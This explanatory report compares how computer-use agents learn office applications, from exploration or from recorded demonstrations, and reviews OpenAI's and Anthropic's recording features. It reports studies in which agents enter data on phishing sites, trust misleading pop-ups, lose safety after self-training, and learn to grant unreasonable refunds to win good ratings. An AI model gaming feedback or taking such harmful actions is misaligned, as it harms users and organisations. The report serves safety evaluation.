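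Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that operate a screen. Two experts wrote 300 tasks, each with harmless instructions that lead to a hazard. In some, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site that asks for a password or a misleading pop-up. In others, the agent creates the harm, for example by forwarding a document that contains confidential credentials. Entering personal information on a phishing site counted as harm, but just opening the site didn't.

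Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks. The published figures imply about 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while most of the other agents exceeded 90%. These rates are high partly because each agent attempted each task three times, and Ding and colleagues counted a task as harmful if any attempt caused harm. Sonnet's rate per attempt could be anywhere from 24%, if every affected task went wrong once, to 73%, if they all went wrong every time. More importantly, every task contained a hazard by design, so the study shows how agents react to a hazard but not how often they meet one in an ordinary office.

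Still, two of its findings are relevant to exploration. Models refused far more often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the harmful purpose explicit, and most refusals came in the first few steps. Sonnet's rate also rose to 92.7% in a system where one model splits the task into smaller ones for another to carry out, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the small tasks hiding the overall purpose. An exploring agent also works through small tasks. "Find out what this button does" sounds harmless for any button, and the agent may be hundreds of steps into its search when it reaches a dangerous one. Whether exploring agents are more careless than agents doing ordinary work remains untested.

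Pop-ups would be a particular problem for exhaustive exploration. In the 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups, Sonnet clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up in 94% of tasks, and Opus did so in 44%. An agent that tries every control on the screen will click that option too unless someone tells it not to.

The rates of 73.0% on a screen and 15.2% with tools do not show that agents are five times as dangerous on a screen. *SEAM* (2026), which tests for harms that an agent can foresee only by combining two harmless facts, does not compare such rates across benchmarks because the kinds of harm differ. Its cases include allergies and medication interactions.

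What an agent learns beforehand could raise or lower these rates. In the DroidTool experiments, each procedure in the agent's guide to an app had to include a safety note. The instructions, included in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, were to say whether the procedure only reads data and to warn before any control that changes something. A warning about Submit might prevent a real mistake later. The guides didn't improve the agent's success rate, but that is a poor measure of whether the warnings work.

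*OSGuard* (2026) provides a better test. One part tests whether a safety filter can judge a proposed action against the user's request and the computer's current state. In another part, agents complete whole tasks under additional safety constraints. Running this second part with and without an agent's own notes would show whether the warnings in those notes work.

Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, use exploration for safety. Their agent starts from one demonstrated task and searches for other requests that would lead to screens with sensitive information. Engineers can then train working agents to hand control to the user on those screens. In the expense application, the exploring agent might start from a recording of one claim and find the page with the employee's bank details, which the recording did not show.

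### When learning changes the agent's caution

Training can also make an agent less careful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent, a computer-use agent that sets its own practice tasks, concentrates on the points where it failed, and trains on the results. Its 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests and avoided phishing links before this training, but carried out the requests and clicked the links afterwards. It became less safe in most of the risk categories in the benchmark they used.

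Models that trained on their own coding problems also became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One model's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. An additional round of safety training raised the share of safe responses in one affected model only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

None of this shows that human recordings would be safer training material. Shao and colleagues didn't train SEAgent's model on demonstrations for comparison, and earlier research they cite found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. The cause may be further training in general, whether or not exploration produced the data.

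An agent that learns by reading notes can still become less safe, even though its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of programming tasks and summarise its strategies. They then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without these summaries in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

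That is a large effect for a text about fixing software, and it should worry anyone who gives an agent long notes. But the study compared the agent's own summaries with no summaries. A programming guide by a human expert might have lowered refusals just as much, by making every request look like another coding task. The result also comes from a single coding agent, so it may not apply to notes about an expense application. A company could check by giving its agent a set of harmful requests with and without the skill file.

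An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues let an agent store its past cases and the customers' ratings over 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was one simulated history with few test requests, so the timing means little. An agent exploring the expense application could make a similar mistake if a model scored its practice claims by whether the application accepted them. The application might accept a claim in the wrong category without showing an error, and the claim would then get full marks.

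Skills that an agent saves as programs carry a related risk, because a function that is harmless in the task the agent wrote it for may be unsafe in the next. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a function for doing so. It then receives an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Across the models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the saved function was insecure or because the agent used a sound one without the necessary checks. SkillWeaver tests whether its functions run, which wouldn't reveal this kind of fault.

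### What can go wrong with a recording

Demonstrations on a live application can also do harm, although they look safer than autonomous exploration, mainly because a person decides what to press. If an employee invents a taxi fare for the recording instead of filing a genuine claim, the manager receives a false claim, just as when an agent practises. Discarding a failed recording doesn't remove the claim, so an employee who needs three takes may submit three claims.

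People have an advantage here because they usually know what Submit does, and they can warn the manager beforehand or withdraw the extra claims afterwards. They are less reliable in parts of the application they rarely use, which are also the parts a company would most like recorded.

The second risk is to privacy. A recording from an employee's own account can show colleagues' names, bank details, or a chat message in the corner of the screen, and vendors of recording features warn about this. Deleting the video doesn't necessarily remove these details, because the list of controls from the accessibility tree may contain the same names as text, and a model may copy one into the skill file as an example. *Work2Skill*'s instruction to generalise such details may help, but its experiments don't show how often one still ends up in the skill file.

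Exploring agents also take screenshots, and the amount of private information in a screenshot seems to depend more on the account than on whether a person or an agent is using it. Murty and colleagues, whose agents stayed logged out on live sites, released their screenshots to other researchers. SAGE's developers used test accounts but still withheld their screenshots and complete recordings, because the images might contain private or licensed content. A demonstration in an employee's working account will usually contain more private information than either. The employee could record in a test account instead, but the company would have to set one up and would lose the saving from recording work that somebody had to do anyway.

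The agent may also copy a shortcut that was safe only in the recorded case. Suppose the employee skips Preview because the claim is for $18 and easy to check by eye. An agent that learns from this recording may skip Preview on a $4,000 claim with 30 receipts.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Shao and colleagues, who wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a short history of earlier actions that had earned good feedback, then a new request for which the same action would be wrong. In one medical case, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths had earned good feedback, but the new patient had been shot. Seven leading models chose an action against the interests of the user or the organisation in an average of 71.8% of cases when given the history, and in none without it.

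The researchers wrote these histories to mislead, so 71.8% isn't the rate to expect from ordinary recordings. The histories were also short texts with ratings, while a recording shows the person's screen and has no ratings. Even so, the rate fell to zero without the histories, which is strong evidence that an example of success can lead a model to make a mistake it would otherwise avoid. Telling the models to treat the examples as references and decide for themselves reduced the rate to 51.4%. *Work2Skill*'s rule against treating a recorded change as permission is more specific, but its experiments don't test how well agents obey it.

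An exploring agent's notes could be misleading in the same way, because they also record what worked in a particular case. But the agent can try a second case before it writes the note, while a single recording contains only one.

### Comparing the application before and after

Measuring harm directly would require a test copy of an application, filled with invented employees, claims and messages, and a mail server that stores outgoing messages without delivering them. Researchers would save the copy's complete state before and after the agent learns, once from an employee's recording and once from exploration, starting from the same data each time. The self-hosted websites that SkillWeaver explored would be a good place to start, because researchers who run them have administrative access and the source code.

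The definition in *Task Success Is Not Enough* needs little adaptation. Let *W* be the set of changes made during learning, *A* the changes that somebody actually wanted, and *B* the routine bookkeeping that the application does by itself, such as updating the time of the last login. The side effects are then

W \ (A ∪ B)

that is, everything in *W* that is in neither *A* nor *B*. For exploration, *A* is practically empty, because nobody needs a practice claim. For a recording of a genuine taxi claim, *A* contains that claim and the e-mail to the manager. If the employee made up the fare, *A* is empty too. Leaving an identical copy running without any user would help to identify *B*.

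Comparing only the first and last states would miss some changes. If an agent creates a claim and then deletes it, the final list shows no trace of it, but the manager may have received two e-mails. The researchers therefore also need a log of every change. For a system like OSExpert, they would have to save the state just before each restart, which would otherwise erase the evidence. A checklist of forbidden outcomes wouldn't be enough. Rosset and colleagues review the whole of each finished run in a separate pass, looking for unrequested purchases and similar extras, because nobody can list in advance every way a task may go wrong.

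Raw totals of side effects would favour demonstrations, since a short recording touches far fewer controls than a long search. A fairer comparison would report side effects per learning session and per additional test task the agent can complete afterwards. If exploration caused six side effects and made 12 more tasks possible, while a recording caused one and made two more possible, the two methods would be equal by the second measure. The researchers should list irreversible actions separately, because one payment to a stranger matters more than 20 changed display settings.

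Measuring the rate of rare accidents would require many sessions. If nothing irreversible happens in 30 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% per session, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sessions without an accident. This would be expensive for recordings, which need a person each time, but an exploring agent could run overnight on many copies of the application.

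Researchers could also use the same test copy to measure privacy leaks. If the invented employees have distinctive names and account numbers, a simple text search will show how many of those names and numbers end up in the finished skill files.

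## Products that learn from a recorded walkthrough

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a feature that turns a recording of someone's work into a skill file. The idea, which researchers call programming by demonstration (PBD), is decades old. A person performs a task, and the software writes a program from their actions, so that people who can't code can automate their own routines. For a long time, PBD had little success outside research.

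### Why the older systems failed

In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looked back on three programming-by-demonstration (PBD) systems she had helped build. The central difficulty is that the software must pick the intended program out of infinitely many, and users rarely provide more than a handful of examples. One taxi claim filed under "Client travel", for example, doesn't show which other expenses belong there.

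SMARTedit, a text editor, guessed which program the user was demonstrating and narrowed down its guesses with each new example. If the user made a mistake in one example, no program fitted them all, so the editor stopped making predictions. The user then had to start again, often without knowing why.

CoScripter recorded web tasks as a list of steps in plain English. When it misread a step in the middle, the rest of the script usually went wrong too. CoScripter still reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice the errors.

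Sheepdog learned to fix the network settings of Windows laptops from recordings of experts. It stored each procedure as a statistical model that people couldn't read, so they could only find out what it would do by running it. System administrators worried that a procedure might wipe a client's hard disk. As Lau points out, an accuracy of 99% isn't good enough if the other 1% can be destructive. If 1% of runs destroyed something, a procedure that ran every working day would do so two or three times a year.

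*SUGILITE* (2017) introduced a smartphone system that can generalise from a single demonstration, because the user also says what the task is. For example, a user says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then demonstrates the order in the Starbucks app. The system finds "iced cappuccino" both in the command and on the menu, so it treats the drink as a value that can change. It treats the neighbouring menu items as other possible values, as Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021) explain in *Demonstration + Natural Language*.

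This matching doesn't help when the command leaves out the reason for a choice. Someone who taps a restaurant in a list may want the cheapest steakhouse, the place with the most reviews, or the one offering 1,000 bonus points. The recording is the same in all three cases. Sugilite therefore asks the user to explain the choice aloud, turns the explanation into a search of the items on the screen, and highlights the results. If the search also finds other restaurants, Sugilite highlights them in a second colour, and the user explains what sets the right one apart. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents* that this helped users describe what they meant more accurately.

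### OpenAI's Record & Replay

OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 as part of Codex, its desktop app for agents. According to OpenAI's guide, *Record & Replay*, the user first gives Codex some context and approves the recording, then does the task while Codex observes their actions and the contents of the windows. When they stop, Codex inspects the recording and drafts a skill file that explains when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. The user can edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it.

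To use the skill, the person starts a new conversation, asks for it by name or description, and supplies whatever is different this time. In one of OpenAI's examples, an employee filing expenses would record an $18 taxi claim once and later give Codex a new amount, client and receipt.

Codex reads the skill file as context and picks its actions from what it finds on the screen. It doesn't replay the recorded clicks, so the name is a little misleading. A simple macro recorder stores the position of each click and repeats it, so if an update moves Submit to where Preview used to be, the macro submits the claim when it should preview it. Codex has a good chance of coping with that change. It can also complete the task without using the screen, through plugins, which can connect it directly to other services.

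This flexibility makes the agent harder to test than a macro, because it can act differently on two runs with the same file. A recorded step can also become meaningless when the agent takes a different route. If Codex files the claim through a plugin, there may be no Preview button, and the instruction "click Preview" is useless unless the file also explains that the employee was checking the total.

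### Anthropic's Record a skill

Anthropic released Record a skill in July for Cowork, the part of its Claude app for longer office tasks. Anthropic already had a more limited version for browser tasks, "Record a workflow", which its *Release notes* (2026) list under December 2025.

The newer feature captures the screen, clicks, typing and, unless the user mutes the microphone, speech. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, Claude then reviews the recording and puts a proposed skill on a card, where the user can read the full text before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. An employee who has taught Claude to handle taxi claims could extend the skill to hotel bills this way. But a careless second recording could spoil a working skill, so the user has more reason to read an update closely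 than a new skill.

Once saved, the skill works like one written by hand. Claude uses a description of at most 200 characters to decide whether to load it. If the description is something like "files expense claims", Claude might load the taxi instructions for a hotel bill and put the bill under "Client travel".

Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots in the Cowork task that produced the skill, but not the video or audio. Deleting the task removes the screenshots. An employee who deletes only the skill file probably leaves them behind.

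### Problems the companies expect

User guides are weak evidence of how well a product works, but they show which problems the company expects. OpenAI recommends recording workflows that have stable steps and clear success criteria, and that the user already knows how to do. It advises users to state their goal and which inputs might vary before they record, and afterwards to add any hidden preferences that matter, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. For example, the skill that Codex drafts from the taxi recording might contain the right category but not the rule for choosing it, which the employee would have to add.

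Anthropic recommends talking during the recording for the same reason. Users can explain aloud why they skip a step or how they choose between two options, which the screen doesn't show. This only helps if they give their reasons. In the forum thread under OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, one user says narration is often little more than "I click here", which is hard for both AI and humans to follow. Sugilite handles this better because it asks about a particular choice and shows the user how it interpreted the answer. Neither company's guide describes such a step. Users could get part of the benefit by asking the model to list the choices in the recording that it can't explain.

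OpenAI also tells users to stop recording when the workflow is complete and leave out unrelated cleanup, presumably because the model might treat the cleanup as part of the task. If the employee submits the claim and then deletes a few old drafts, the skill might include deleting drafts after every claim.

Anthropic's limit of about ten minutes on recordings should rarely matter for short office tasks. The recordings in *Work2Skill* averaged less than two minutes, though narration would make them longer. The limit is more of a problem for longer tasks, such as preparing a tax return. A countdown appears about a minute before the end, and when it reaches zero, Claude receives everything captured so far, as if the user had clicked "Done". The skill might then lack the final steps, which often check the work and submit it.

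Both companies warn users to keep secrets and sensitive information out of recordings. Anthropic adds that the recorder captures everything on the screen, so users should close any files, apps and conversations they don't want recorded. OpenAI also asks for realistic inputs, and an expense claim is hardly realistic without a client's name and a receipt. An invented client in a test account would keep the inputs realistic without exposing sensitive information.

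### What the user's review can catch

Lau recommended giving users a procedure they can read and correct without retraining the system, and both products do this. If the draft puts all travel under "Client travel", the employee can change one line. Sheepdog's users would have had to record another demonstration and retrain the model.

Reading the file works best for catching mistakes about things the reader knows. The employee will probably spot a wrong category, but if they have never filed a claim above the spending limit, they may not notice that the file has no instructions for one. A skill file also looks finished, and people who didn't watch CoScripter's scripts closely may not read a page of instructions closely either.

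The verification step in OpenAI's skill files addresses the problem Lau saw with CoScripter, which reported success after going wrong. But the same model writes the procedure and the check from the same recording. If the check only confirms that the new claim appears in the list, a claim filed in the wrong category will pass.

Neither guide requires a trial run before saving the skill. Anthropic recommends testing skills, but mostly to check that Claude loads them when it should. Since August, its Enterprise customers have also been able to scan third-party skills for malicious content. The scan could catch a skill that tries to steal passwords, but it isn't meant to catch one that picks the wrong expense category. A better test for the expense application would be to give the agent a second, different claim and watch it until it reaches the Submit button.

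### Availability since the summer

Both features started on Macs only, and neither company seems to have extended them since. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland when it launched recording. Recording also requires Computer Use, the feature that lets Codex operate desktop apps, so an organisation that turns off Computer Use loses recording too. OpenAI's announcement *Now in Europe* extends Computer Use to the excluded regions but doesn't list recording among the new features there. The October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) don't mention a wider release either.

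Anthropic offers recording on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on Free or Enterprise, and its release notes up to 12 November list no change. Unlike the recorder, Cowork itself runs on Windows and Linux and is available on Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. A company whose staff all use Windows therefore can't use either recorder, but it could still write the skill file by hand or have an agent explore the application and write one.

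### The missing success rates

Neither guide gives a success rate or a count of unwanted actions, so a company can't learn from them how often any of this works. OpenAI's advice to choose stable steps doesn't show how often changing steps ruin a skill, and a warning about passwords doesn't show how many end up in recordings.

There also seem to be no independent tests of these products. In Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026), which covered Anthropic's launch, the reporter confirmed that the feature was live in their own account and thought it could be one of Claude's most practical upgrades, but didn't report trying it on a task. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations* describes the feature and mentions a similar one from OpenAI, also without a test. The closest substitute is *Work2Skill*, a controlled test of the same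 idea that uses its own recorder and instructions for generating skills rather than those of the products.

If either company publishes results from customers, the reported success rate will depend heavily on which skills it counts, because people keep the skills that work and abandon the others. Suppose users save 100 skills, of which 40 succeed 90% of the time and 60 succeed 30% of the time, and they give up on the second group after a week. The average success rate would be 90% for the skills still in use, but 54% for all the skills they saved. A useful figure would include the first attempt with every saved skill. It would also need a no-documentation baseline, since current models can already do many of these tasks.
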